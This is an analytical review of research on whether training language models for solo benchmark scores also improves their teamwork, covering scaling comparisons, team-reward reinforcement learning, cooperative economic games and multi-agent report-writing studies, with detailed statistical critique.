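Developers improve each generation of models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a model solves alone. If this also improved teamwork, nobody would need to train for teamwork separately. Hu and colleagues conclude from the scores of 41 models that it does not improve teamwork, but those scores support only a weaker claim. Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they changed the reward used in training. In their experiment, training for solo scores usually helped the team too, but less than training for the team's result did.

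### Newer models of the same size

Hu and colleagues tested 31 Qwen models from Alibaba and 10 Llama models from Meta, with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters. Comparing generations at one size helps to separate better training from greater size. The tests fall into three groups:

- **Solo ability.** This is the average of MATH-500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.
- **Understanding others.** ToMBench, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, introduced, has 2,860 questions about what characters in short stories believe, want or mean. *EmoBench* (2024) has 400 questions about what people feel and how to respond to them.
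- **Planning with others.** CoordinationQA comes from Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*. It takes 66 situations from four cooperative games and asks three questions about each: one about the state of the game, one about the partner's intentions or needs, and one about the best next action.

The table compares the first and last generation at each size. Most of the averages are calculated from the individual models' published scores.

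| Models | Solo | Understanding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B → Qwen3 8B | 0.23 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B → Qwen3 14B | 0.28 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.49 |
| Qwen 72B → Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.39 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 0.51 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.33 → 0.50 |

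Solo scores rose the most in every row of the table. Hu and colleagues describe planning as largely flat at around 8 billion parameters, which fits the table. They also describe little or no upward trend at around 72 billion, but Qwen's 72B models rose from 0.39 to 0.47, 0.51 and then 0.52 over four generations. Llama's 70B models fell from 0.50 to 0.41 between Llama 3 and 3.1, although their solo scores rose, then returned to 0.50 with Llama 3.3.

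Even the flat result at 8 billion parameters is uncertain. With 198 questions, the 95% interval for Qwen's gain of 0.07 runs from about −0.02 to 0.16. The result also depends on Qwen3 8B, which scored much lower on planning than the smaller Qwen3 4B (0.35 versus 0.47). At 4 billion parameters, planning scores rose from 0.27 in Qwen1.5 to 0.47 in Qwen3.

The evidence for a plateau is stronger on the questions about the best next action. None of the 41 models got more than 36% of these right. Qwen2 72B, from 2024, scored highest, and the much newer Qwen3 235B reached 33%.

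### Does size matter when solo scores are equal?

The same data can be used to compare models with similar solo scores but different sizes.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Solo (smaller, larger) | Planning (smaller, larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen1.5 72B | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.31, 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen2 72B | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.35, 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.52 |
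| Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.47, 0.33 |

In the first two rows, the larger model plans much better. This could mean that size helps in a way the solo tests don't measure, but models with equal averages can also have very different strengths. Qwen3 1.7B matches Qwen1.5 72B's average only because it scores far higher on MATH-500 (0.73 to 0.44). The larger model scores higher on the other three solo tests. In the last two rows, the larger model has no advantage.

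Across all 41 models, the correlation between solo and planning scores is 0.83, and the correlation between planning scores and the logarithm of model size is just under 0.8. In a regression on both, each still predicts planning scores when the other is held fixed. An extra 0.10 in solo score goes with about 0.03 more in planning, and a model ten times as large scores about 0.05 higher. These numbers, calculated from the published scores, cover only two model families. But they are hard to reconcile with the study's title, *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, because models that score higher alone do score higher on planning, though by much less than their solo gains might suggest.

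Hu and colleagues also report diminishing returns, based on logarithmic curves fitted to the scores. But a rising logarithmic curve always flattens, so its shape is not evidence of diminishing returns. Average planning scores are 0.28 for models with solo scores below 0.3, 0.35 between 0.3 and 0.5, 0.40 between 0.5 and 0.65, and 0.51 above 0.65. The last increase is the steepest. Planning scores may level off at the very top, since Qwen3 235B has the highest solo score (0.80) but six other models score higher on planning.

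### Are the gains comparable?

A gain of 0.10 can mean different things on different tests. Guessing scores about 25% on GPQA, 10% on MMLU-Pro and almost nothing on the mathematics and programming tests. On *EmoBench*, guessing scores 24.1% on questions about choosing a response but only 2.6% on questions about understanding emotions, because a model must identify both the emotion and its cause. The top of the scale also differs, with people scoring about 86% on ToMBench.

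The usual correction for guessing is

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, Qwen's solo score at around 8 billion parameters rises from roughly 0.15 to 0.60, and its understanding score rises from 0.32 to 0.46. Guessing therefore does not explain why solo scores rose more. The correction is harder to apply to CoordinationQA, because some of its questions have three options and others have more than ten.

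The choice of solo tests matters more. Between Qwen 7B and Qwen3 8B, the MATH-500 score rose from 0.12 to 0.81, while the GPQA score rose only from 0.28 to 0.36, about as much as the planning score. For the 72B models, the GPQA score rose less than the planning score. GPQA involves no partner, so a small gain on a test doesn't by itself show that the test measures a separate social skill. Developers may have trained the models more for mathematics and programming than for graduate science or card games.

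### Do the questions predict live play?

CoordinationQA is itself a solo test. One model reads a description of a game, picks an answer and never finds out what its partner does next. A third of the questions are about the state of the game, such as how many onions a pot still needs, and may not require thinking about a partner.

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can score well at predicting another player's moves and still respond badly to them. Models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have left it only 0.05 points per round short of the best possible result, but it fell 0.97 short, almost as far as random play, which falls 1.0 short. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may not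 have this problem.

Agashe and colleagues compared question scores with live play, and the two tended to rise together. But they had only four models, too few to establish a correlation unless it is nearly perfect. Live results also depended heavily on the setup. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 of 25 points with two extra steps, one to interpret its partner's move and one to check its own, and 4.3 without them.

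Solo training looks more helpful in a larger test of live play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Reasoning models generally scored above 13 points and ordinary models below 10. The small reasoning model Grok-3-mini beat the ordinary Grok-3, as it had in the mazes. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

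This doesn't contradict the small planning gains that Hu and colleagues found. Qwen3 8B's low GPQA score suggests they ran it with its thinking mode off, so their comparison probably gives little evidence about the effects of reasoning training. Developers build reasoning models largely by rewarding correct solutions to solo problems, and in Hanabi these models also cooperate better than ordinary models. But the two groups differ in other ways too, so only an experiment that changes the training can show what causes the difference in cooperation.

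### Training inside a team

Models can also be trained directly on cooperation. Ramesh and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on records of the cooperative game Hanabi, including ratings of individual moves. Its Hanabi score rose by up to 156%, to within three points of the reasoning model o4-mini. A version trained with the move ratings also gained 11 percentage points on a cooperative group guessing game and did no worse in competition mathematics.

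Another option is to reward models for what they achieve together. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) trained models jointly on the results of their discussions. It reports that training models individually was not enough to make them collaborate effectively, but that joint training improved collaboration, including on unfamiliar subjects.

Feng and colleagues trained only Qwen 3.6 27B in a team of four models. The other three, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, were all larger. The team worked together through debate, LLM-Blender or SLM-MUX. In LLM-Blender, each model answers, one program ranks the answers and another merges the best three. SLM-MUX runs models in parallel and derives a final answer from their outputs.

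The eight tasks included science questions, mathematics, writing fast code for graphics chips and designing drug molecules. The outcome was the team's score on these ordinary problems. Every model could see the whole question, whereas information was divided in the maze, and the models' interests did not conflict as they do in a social dilemma.

Ideally, the reward would be Qwen's marginal contribution, but measuring this directly would require running the partners alone on every question. Feng and colleagues show that this is unnecessary, because their training method compares several attempts at the same question. Let Rⱼ be the team's score on attempt j, and b the partners' average score without Qwen. The method reinforces what Qwen wrote in an attempt according to its advantage, the amount by which the attempt's reward exceeds the average for that question:

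advantage = (Rⱼ − b) − average of (R − b) = Rⱼ − average of R

The partners' score b is the same for every attempt at the question, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. For example, if four attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the partners alone would average 0.5, Qwen's contributions are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting their average of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the average team score of 0.75 from the original four scores gives the same advantages. The real method also divides by the spread of the scores, but b doesn't affect the spread.

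Rewarding Qwen for the team's result therefore gives the same training signal as rewarding its contribution. If the team always succeeds or always fails at a question, every advantage is zero and Qwen learns nothing from that question. The signal is also noisy because everything Qwen writes in an attempt gets the same credit, so a partner's mistake can count against a helpful message. Averaging over many attempts should reduce this noise.

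### Team reward against solo reward

Feng and colleagues compared Qwen trained with team reward against the untrained Qwen and four other versions. Two were trained with standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and DAPO, which rewarded Qwen's own answers. The third only received a prompt explaining how the team worked. The fourth was trained to imitate what it had written in successful team attempts. The table shows average scores over the eight tasks, in percent.

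| Version of Qwen | Alone | LLM-Blender team | Debate team | SLM-MUX team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.4 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Solo reward (GRPO) | 52.6 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Solo reward (DAPO) | 52.0 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Prompt only | 49.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Imitation | 52.4 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Team reward | 52.3 to 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

Team reward produced the best team in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and team method, and raised the average by 4.0 to 5.4 points. The team never did worse with the Qwen trained this way than with the untrained Qwen. Some individual gains are small compared with the uncertainty, because some test sets are small and each score comes from one attempt per question. The consistency across tasks is therefore better evidence than any single result.

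Training models on solo reward also improved their teams. Feng and colleagues found that GRPO improved the team in 19 of the 24 combinations and DAPO in 21. But teams gained only about half as much as the models did alone. GRPO raised Qwen's own score by 4.2 points and its teams' scores by 1.1 to 2.9. Explaining the team in a prompt, without training, improved the teams by almost as much as solo training did.

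In a few cases, solo reward raised Qwen's own score but lowered its team's. The clearest case was MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, where DAPO raised Qwen's score by 6.2 points but lowered the SLM-MUX team's by 3.6. GRPO raised Qwen's score by 2.6 points and lowered the team's by the same amount. Only three of the other published results for solo reward, out of 48 in total, were declines, and none was larger than 1.5 points. Training for solo scores can therefore harm a team, but this was rare on the tasks the training targeted.

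The imitation method also shows that a higher solo score need not mean a better teammate. It made Qwen almost as good alone as GRPO did, but the imitation-trained model's teams did worst or second worst of all the trained and prompted versions.

### Did Qwen become a better teammate or just a better model?

Team reward also made Qwen better alone, often by more than solo reward did. On GPQA Diamond, the version trained in LLM-Blender teams gained 20.2 points alone. Part of the team's improvement may therefore come from having a stronger member. Feng and colleagues published two figures that help to separate the effects. "Rescue" is the share of questions that Qwen gets wrong alone but the team gets right, and "drag" is the share that Qwen gets right alone but the team gets wrong. For tasks with right and wrong answers,

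team score = Qwen's solo score + rescue − drag

The table shows, in percentage points, how each part changed with team reward. The parts don't add up exactly because some tasks give partial credit and one task lacks usable records for SLM-MUX.

| Team method | Solo score | Rescue | Drag | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Blender | +6.3 | −2.4 | −0.7 | +4.8 |
| Debate | +6.0 | −3.3 | −1.5 | +4.0 |
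| SLM-MUX | +3.9 | +0.9 | −1.2 | +5.4 |

In the first two rows, Qwen improved more alone than its team did, and rescue fell. Both results fit the simple explanation that Qwen became a stronger model and needed less rescuing, although drag also fell.

The SLM-MUX results are the best evidence that team reward taught Qwen something besides solo skill. Team reward raised Qwen's solo score slightly less than GRPO did (3.9 points against 4.2), but raised the team's score five times as much as GRPO did. Because SLM-MUX runs the models in parallel, Qwen may have learned to be right where its partners tend to fail, rather than to discuss problems better.

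Clearer writing may also matter in teams that merge answers. On one chemistry question, Qwen's contribution shrank from 34,350 characters to 4,059 after training, and the team switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Feng and colleagues report that contributions became shorter throughout their records.

### New tasks, new team methods and stronger partners

Solo reward looked worse when Qwen faced tasks it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues tested versions trained on other tasks in LLM-Blender teams on 40 olympiad mathematics problems. Compared with the team using untrained Qwen, the team scored 20 points lower after solo training with GRPO, 25 points lower after solo training with DAPO, and 7.5 points higher after training with team reward. They suggest that solo training made Qwen focus on solving problems by itself, even when they were too hard for it. The drops are large, but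 they amount to only eight and ten problems, and the gain to three. On 103 computational biology questions, team reward raised the score by 4.8 points and DAPO made no difference.

The benefit also carried over to ways of organising the team that Qwen hadn't trained in. After Qwen trained in LLM-Blender teams, teams writing graphics code gained 9.6 points in Mixture-of-Agents, where models improve on each other's answers in layers, and 6.3 points in Heterogeneous Swarms, which searches for good roles for each model. In Heterogeneous Swarms, teams with the two solo-reward versions of Qwen scored 2.9 and 5.2 points lower than the team with the untrained Qwen.

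Feng and colleagues also replaced the partners with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and retrained Qwen with them. Team reward raised the score for graphics code from 17.4% to 25.4%, while the solo methods, GRPO and DAPO, reached 18.5% and 22.3%. On a second task, ranking genes by their effect in laboratory experiments, team reward raised the score by 1.1 points and both solo methods lowered it, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to help much stronger ones, but because Qwen was retrained, it does not test whether a model trained with one set of partners would work well with another.

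## Which predictor does best when size, reasoning and benchmark scores are tested together?

Size, reasoning and solo scores overlap, so a comparison based on one of them may pick up the effect of another. Kumar and colleagues put all three into the same regressions, using 41 open-weight models (a different set from the 41 Qwen and Llama models that Hu and colleagues compared). Size best predicted how cooperatively a model played games. When teams of the same models wrote scientific reports, the best predictor depended on what the reports were judged on.

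### Six games for two groups of five

Ten copies of one model play each game in two groups of five. Most games last five rounds, and each model plays each game 50 times in the standard setup. The table's equilibrium column gives the choice at the Nash equilibrium that Kumar and colleagues use for comparison, and the last column gives the Pareto optimum.

| Game | Each player chooses | Equilibrium | Best for everyone |
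|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | effort, 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool | tokens to take, 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | tokens to take, then whom to punish | 10, no punishment | 0 |
| Collective risk | tokens to give per round, 0 to 10 | 0 | about 1 |
| O-Ring | units to withdraw for work, 0 to 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Public goods | how to divide 10 tokens | keep all | give all to own group |

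The common pool is a social dilemma. It starts with 100 tokens, and whatever the players leave triples and goes to all ten in equal shares:

payoff = tokens taken + 3 × (100 − total taken) / 10

Each player gets 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes 10. Taking one more token earns a player 1 but lowers every player's share, including their own, by 0.3, so that player gains 0.7 and the other nine lose a total of 2.7.

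The O-Ring game takes its name from the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can ruin the whole product. Players withdraw units from a shared pool of 200 to do their work, at a cost of one point per unit. A player's quality is the number of units withdrawn divided by 10, and a group's output is

output = 1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (the five members' qualities multiplied together)

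If both groups reach an output of 50, every player receives 20 points. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

| Everyone withdraws | Output per group | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ = 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.6⁵ = 54 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 10 | 1,000 × 0.50 × 1⁵ = 500 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

When everyone withdraws 6, a player who drops to 5 lowers the group's output to 46 and loses the reward for all ten. Nobody gains by changing their choice, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Like the weakest-link game, the O-Ring game mostly tests whether players can settle on the right number, and it gives them little temptation to exploit anyone.

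Some of the published prompts contain mistakes. The public goods prompt gives the group size as eight instead of five, so a token given to the group appears to return 0.25 to the giver instead of 0.40. All the models received the same wrong number, but it may have affected those that calculate payoffs more than those that don't.

### Size does best in the games

The first regression predicts how far a model's play is from the Pareto optimum, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the equilibrium in the table. Kumar and colleagues call this measure "Pareto proximity", although a higher number means the play is further from the optimum. The regression allows for differences between games, model families and individual models.

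| Predictor | Change in distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model ten times as large | −0.058 | −0.099 to −0.016 |
| Thinking variant | +0.021 | −0.067 to +0.110 |
| MATH-500 score one standard deviation higher | +0.011 | −0.050 to +0.073 |
| Prompt to think step by step | +0.003 | −0.002 to +0.008 |
| Prompt to consider what others think | −0.035 | −0.040 to −0.030 |

Kumar and colleagues call an effect credible if its 95% interval excludes zero. Of the three facts about the model itself, only size has a credible effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters should bring play 0.058 closer to the optimum, so going from 1 billion to 70 billion, or 1.85 tenfold increases, should bring it 0.11 closer, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. In the common-pool game, that would mean taking about one token less out of ten. If all ten players did so, each would earn about two points more.

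Model size has a modest effect. Models played 0.52 closer to the optimum in the weakest-link game than in the collective-risk game, nearly five times the difference between a 1-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model. Asking agents to consider what others think had the same effect as making the model four times as large. Model family also matters, with a standard deviation of 0.084 between families. Being one standard deviation more cooperative than the average family is equivalent to the effect of a 28-fold increase in size.

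The result for thinking variants is inconclusive. It doesn't support the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride, but the interval is wide. Thinking could move play towards the equilibrium by as much as an increase from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters moves it away. Seven of the thinking variants have an ordinary counterpart of the same size in the study, and comparing only these pairs would be a more direct test.

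MATH-500 is the only benchmark tested alongside size in this regression, and its scores look unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B scores 51.2 on MATH-500, below the 55.2 of Qwen3-0.6B, a model one-fifteenth its size. On GPQA Diamond, the larger model scores 81.7 and the smaller one 22.9. Some MATH-500 scores come from developers' reports and others from Kumar and colleagues' own runs, which may explain the odd order. Errors like these usually pull a predictor's coefficient towards zero, so MATH-500 may have been a weaker predictor than size partly because size is easier to measure. Another benchmark might have done better.

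The size effect probably reflects understanding as well as willingness to cooperate. Small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B often chose numbers close to 10 whatever the game. They put in 9.9 to 10 units of effort in the weakest-link game, took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, and gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where about one was enough. Always answering 10 looks fully cooperative in the weakest-link game but completely selfish in the common-pool game. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 took only 4.1 to 5.3 tokens from the pool and gave 1.0 to 2.1 in the collective-risk game, so they at least adjusted to the rules.

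### Teams that write scientific reports

Kumar and colleagues then had the same models work as research teams. Each project has four teams of two or three agents, all copies of one model. The first team prepares a dataset, the second builds statistical models, the third evaluates them and the fourth writes the report. The teams share work mainly through files, but they can also send messages or ask another team to redo something. The writing team can't run code, so it depends on what the other teams have produced.

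The four datasets concern animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources. All are artificial, so the correct findings are known. The teams share a budget of $0.50 to $10, which pays for all the text they read or write. Agents are warned to finish quickly when 30% of the budget is left and ordered to stop new work at 15%.

GPT-5.4-mini, acting as judge, gave each report three scores, which the study expresses on a scale from 0 to 1:

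- Accuracy is how well the report describes the real patterns in the data.
- Quality is how rigorous the analysis is and how well the report presents it.
- Completeness is how many of seven standard sections have real content.

Accuracy is the least reliable of the three scores. A second judge, from Google, agreed well with the main judge on quality (r = 0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less on accuracy (0.59). Two human experts who rated 50 of the reports also agreed least on accuracy. The reports were mostly inaccurate, with the main judge giving them an average of 0.255, so there was little variation for any predictor to explain.

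The study scored only teams and never had a single agent write the report, so it can't show how much a model loses by working in a team. A model may also write better reports simply because it is better at data analysis, which none of the benchmarks in the regression measures directly.

### The best predictor depends on the outcome

The second regression uses a model's play in the six games, its benchmark scores, its size and whether it is a thinking variant to predict the three scores. It also allows for the dataset, the budget and other conditions. Kumar and colleagues have published two versions, and the table shows the coefficients from the earlier one, which covered 34 models and left out MATH-500. According to the methods section, every predictor is scaled in standard deviations. Brackets mark effects whose 95% interval includes zero.

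| Predictor | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm) | +0.015 | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Thinking variant | −0.013 | (−0.004) | (+0.021) |
| IFEval | (+0.002) | +0.098 | +0.122 |
| MMLU-Pro | (−0.001) | −0.122 | −0.225 |
| Weakest link: effort | +0.048 | +0.091 | +0.150 |
| O-Ring: units withdrawn | −0.008 | −0.146 | −0.216 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | (−0.022) | +0.827 | +0.748 |
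| Common pool with sanctions: tokens taken | (−0.006) | −0.632 | −0.578 |
| Collective risk: tokens given | (0.000) | +0.012 | (−0.004) |
| Public goods: tokens given to group | −0.041 | +0.321 | (+0.001) |

Among the ordinary predictors, size has the largest positive effect on accuracy, while IFEval has the largest on quality and completeness. The IFEval result makes some sense, because a model that follows instructions well will include the required sections even if its findings are wrong.

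The latest version adds seven models, bringing the total to 41, and the MATH-500 benchmark. These additions changed which effects counted as credible, and no predictor is consistently best. Larger size still predicts better quality and completeness, but no longer better accuracy. Thinking variants now do worse on completeness as well as accuracy. Higher IFEval scores predict better results on all three outcomes, and higher MATH-500 scores do so on two. Higher MMLU-Pro scores predict better results on some outcomes and worse results on others.

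IFEval's strong result depends heavily on one model. Among the 34 models in the earlier version, gpt-oss-20b's score of 30.1 is 3.8 standard deviations below the average and accounts for about 42% of the variation in IFEval scores. Kumar and colleagues ran the test themselves because OpenAI had not published a score. The same model does well on GPQA Diamond, so its low IFEval score may reflect a problem with the test setup. If so, the IFEval coefficient partly reflects how teams of one wrongly scored model performed.

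The result for thinking variants isn't an exact measure of how much turning on reasoning lowers accuracy. The ordinary and thinking variants of the Qwen3 models have the same MMLU-Pro score, so the regression treats them as equally able, although reasoning clearly changes what they can do. In all seven matched pairs, the thinking variant used more tokens per project, from 9% more for a small Granite model to three times as many for Qwen3-30B.

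### How a useful skill can get a negative coefficient

It would be strange if knowing more made a model write worse reports, as the MMLU-Pro row seems to suggest. Kumar and colleagues attribute the negative coefficient to suppression. This can happen when two predictors are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. An invented example with four models shows how it works:

| Model | Instruction score | Knowledge score | Report score |
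|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| R | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| S | 90 | 80 | 70 |

On its own, knowledge looks helpful, since each extra point goes with a report score 0.6 points higher. But the two test scores have a correlation of 0.8, and a regression that includes both fits the data perfectly with

report = 2 × instruction − knowledge − 30

The coefficient for knowledge is now −1. It describes the effect of knowing more than other models with the same instruction score. Few models do, and the main example here is Q, whose report is poor. The coefficient no longer describes what happens when a buyer picks a more knowledgeable model, because such a model usually follows instructions better too.

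The result is also fragile. If Q and R swapped report scores, the formula would become

report = 2 × knowledge − instruction

Two models are enough to reverse which skill helps and which one hurts. MMLU-Pro scores are similarly correlated with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.79 across the 34 models, calculated from the published scores). Collinearity also makes each estimate less precise. With two predictors, it widens the intervals by a factor of 1 / √(1 − r²), which is 1.6 for MMLU-Pro and size. The factor is 2.0 for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which have a correlation of 0.87, so dropping GPQA was sensible.

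The two common-pool games look like an even stronger case. They have the same rules for taking tokens, so models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other. Yet their coefficients for quality are +0.827 and −0.632. Taken literally, the first coefficient means that a difference of two standard deviations in that game changes quality by more than the entire scale. A model that takes one standard deviation more in both games would gain only 0.827 − 0.632 = 0.195.

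Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity to punishment, meaning that models which keep taking tokens when others can sanction them write worse reports. That may be right, but the estimate depends on small differences between two similar numbers. A simpler regression could replace the two predictors with a model's average across both games and its change when sanctions are available. This would directly show how much evidence there is that the change predicts report quality.

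### Thousands of runs, but only 41 models

The study ran 15,682 report projects but, as with the games, running the same models more times doesn't increase the number of models being compared. The latest regression has only 41 models from which to estimate the effects of 11 predictors that are fixed for each model (six games, three benchmarks, size and thinking).

The usual solution is to give each model its own adjustment, called a random effect, for how much better or worse its reports are than predicted. The published equation for the second regression has no such term. It treats two reports by the same model as no more related than reports by different models, so its intervals are too narrow.

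The games show how much this can matter. An earlier version of the first regression adjusted only for model families, while the later version also adjusts for each model.

| Version | Adjustment for each model | Effect of tenfold size | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 models | no | −0.051 (−0.053 to −0.050) | +0.029 (+0.024 to +0.034) |
| 41 models | yes | −0.058 (−0.099 to −0.016) | +0.021 (−0.067 to +0.110) |

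The estimates hardly moved, but the interval for size became almost 30 times as wide and the effect of thinking stopped being credible. The later version also added MATH-500, but that can't explain such a large change. The paper's text still gives the earlier version's figure of 0.051 for the effect of size, while its main table gives 0.058.

A rough calculation suggests what would happen to the report results. If each model contributes m observations, and a share ρ of the unexplained variation is common to all reports by the same model, the intervals should be wider by a factor of about

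√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the earlier report regression, m averages 43. If ρ were 0.10, the intervals would be 2.3 times as wide, and the effect of size on quality would no longer be credible. The effect of size on accuracy would stop being credible at a ρ of 0.03. Both values are quite plausible, since models differ in many ways that no benchmark measures. The O-Ring effects on quality and completeness are much larger relative to their intervals, so they would remain credible at a far higher ρ.

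The strongest models also have the least influence on the results, because Kumar and colleagues sampled conditions instead of running every combination. A small Granite model has 179 conditions, while Gemma 4 31B has six. The five models with the highest MMLU-Pro scores together provide only about 2% of the conditions. The regression therefore mostly describes small and medium-sized models and is a weak guide to the models a company would be most likely to use.

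### Do the games predict better than benchmarks?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile from the six games predicts teamwork beyond general ability. The best evidence is the O-Ring game, where models that withdrew more wrote worse reports on all three measures in both versions. In the earlier version, more effort in the weakest-link game also consistently predicted better results. In the latest version, high scores in games other than O-Ring predict better results on some outcomes and worse results on others.

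Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe models that withdraw more as disengaging from joint work. In the game, however, players contribute by withdrawing units, and a player who withdraws nothing ruins the group's output. Withdrawing 10 is wasteful but still succeeds, while withdrawing 2 fails, so average withdrawal mixes two opposite mistakes. A negative coefficient could mean that wasteful models write worse reports. It could also reflect a habit of answering 10 to everything, in which case the game is mainly a test of whether models understand the rules.

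Teams rarely ran short of the shared budget that was meant to connect the games to the reports. At the study's prices, the average project cost less than the smallest budget, $0.50, for 39 of the 41 models. Budget size also had no credible effect on any of the three outcomes in the earlier regression. Restraint in the common-pool game is therefore very unlikely to have helped teams by saving money.

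The statistical method also gives the games an advantage over the benchmarks. It treats a model's play as a noisy measurement and estimates the true value, but it treats benchmark scores as exact, although the MATH-500 and IFEval scores show that they aren't. The method also lets the report scores influence the estimates of how a model plays. Kumar and colleagues count this as a strength because it uses all the data together. But when a coefficient is as large as 0.827, moving a model's estimated play by a tenth of a standard deviation changes its predicted quality by 0.08. Small shifts in the estimates can therefore make the games appear to fit the reports better than they do.

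One could test whether the games are useful by leaving out each model family in turn, predicting its report scores from benchmarks alone, and measuring how much the predictions improve when the game results are added. Leaving out whole families matters because a regression fitted to three Qwen3 models already contains a lot of information about the fourth. The result would also be more directly useful to a buyer than a coefficient.

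Results from simple games may not carry over to real work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that such games are too simple to justify confident predictions, while complex scenarios make cooperation hard to separate from general reasoning ability. In Kumar and colleagues' study, asking agents to consider what others think made them more cooperative in the games but had no credible effect on the reports or on how work passed between teams. Models that played more cooperatively also didn't use clearly more cooperative language in their team discussions.

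The main practical argument for the games is nevertheless that they are fast and use few tokens. Kumar and colleagues report that they are typically 67 times faster than the report projects and use 38 times fewer tokens. About 20 simulations per game give a fairly stable estimate. If the factor of 38 compares one simulation with one project, 20 simulations of all six games would use about as many tokens as three projects (120 / 38). That is still little for a screening test, as the study ran nearly 400 projects per model. But a buyer can look up published benchmark scores without running any tests, so the games are worth running only if they add something to those scores.

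### What other comparisons find

The large differences between model families in Kumar and colleagues' data fit Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer is the best predictor of its cooperation. However, the comparison favors developer over size or reasoning. Affonso's 25 models come from seven developers, three of which have only one model each, so grouping by developer automatically fits those three models perfectly. Even if developers made no difference, this grouping would explain about 25% of the variation by chance (6 / 24), compared with about 4% for a single number such as size (1 / 24).

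A newer benchmark adds the missing control for solo ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight teamwork skills. In each task, one teammate follows a script that creates a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut or failing to mention a crucial fact. Most of the other teammates are live models. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone with all the information, so a low score reflects poor teamwork more than difficulty with the underlying problem.

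General capability still predicted much of the overall score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. The table shows seven of the models. The overall score is the average of all eight skills.

| Model | Overall | Sharing information | Taking initiative | Handling conflict | Reporting misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 94 | 73 | 30 | 100 |
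| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 91 | 87 | 16 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.1 | 92 | 72 | 8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8 | 40 | 26 | 39 | 87 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4 | 13 | 14 | 27 | 82 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30.8 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 56 |

Here too, the best predictor would depend on the outcome. The strongest models are far ahead at sharing information and taking initiative, but Nemotron 3 Ultra, second to last overall, has the highest score for handling conflict. A model can score 50% on that skill just by refusing to give in to a pushy teammate, even if it doesn't reach the best deal. The leading models usually asked what the teammate needed and then accepted a worse offer, though the deals kept most of the value available to both sides.

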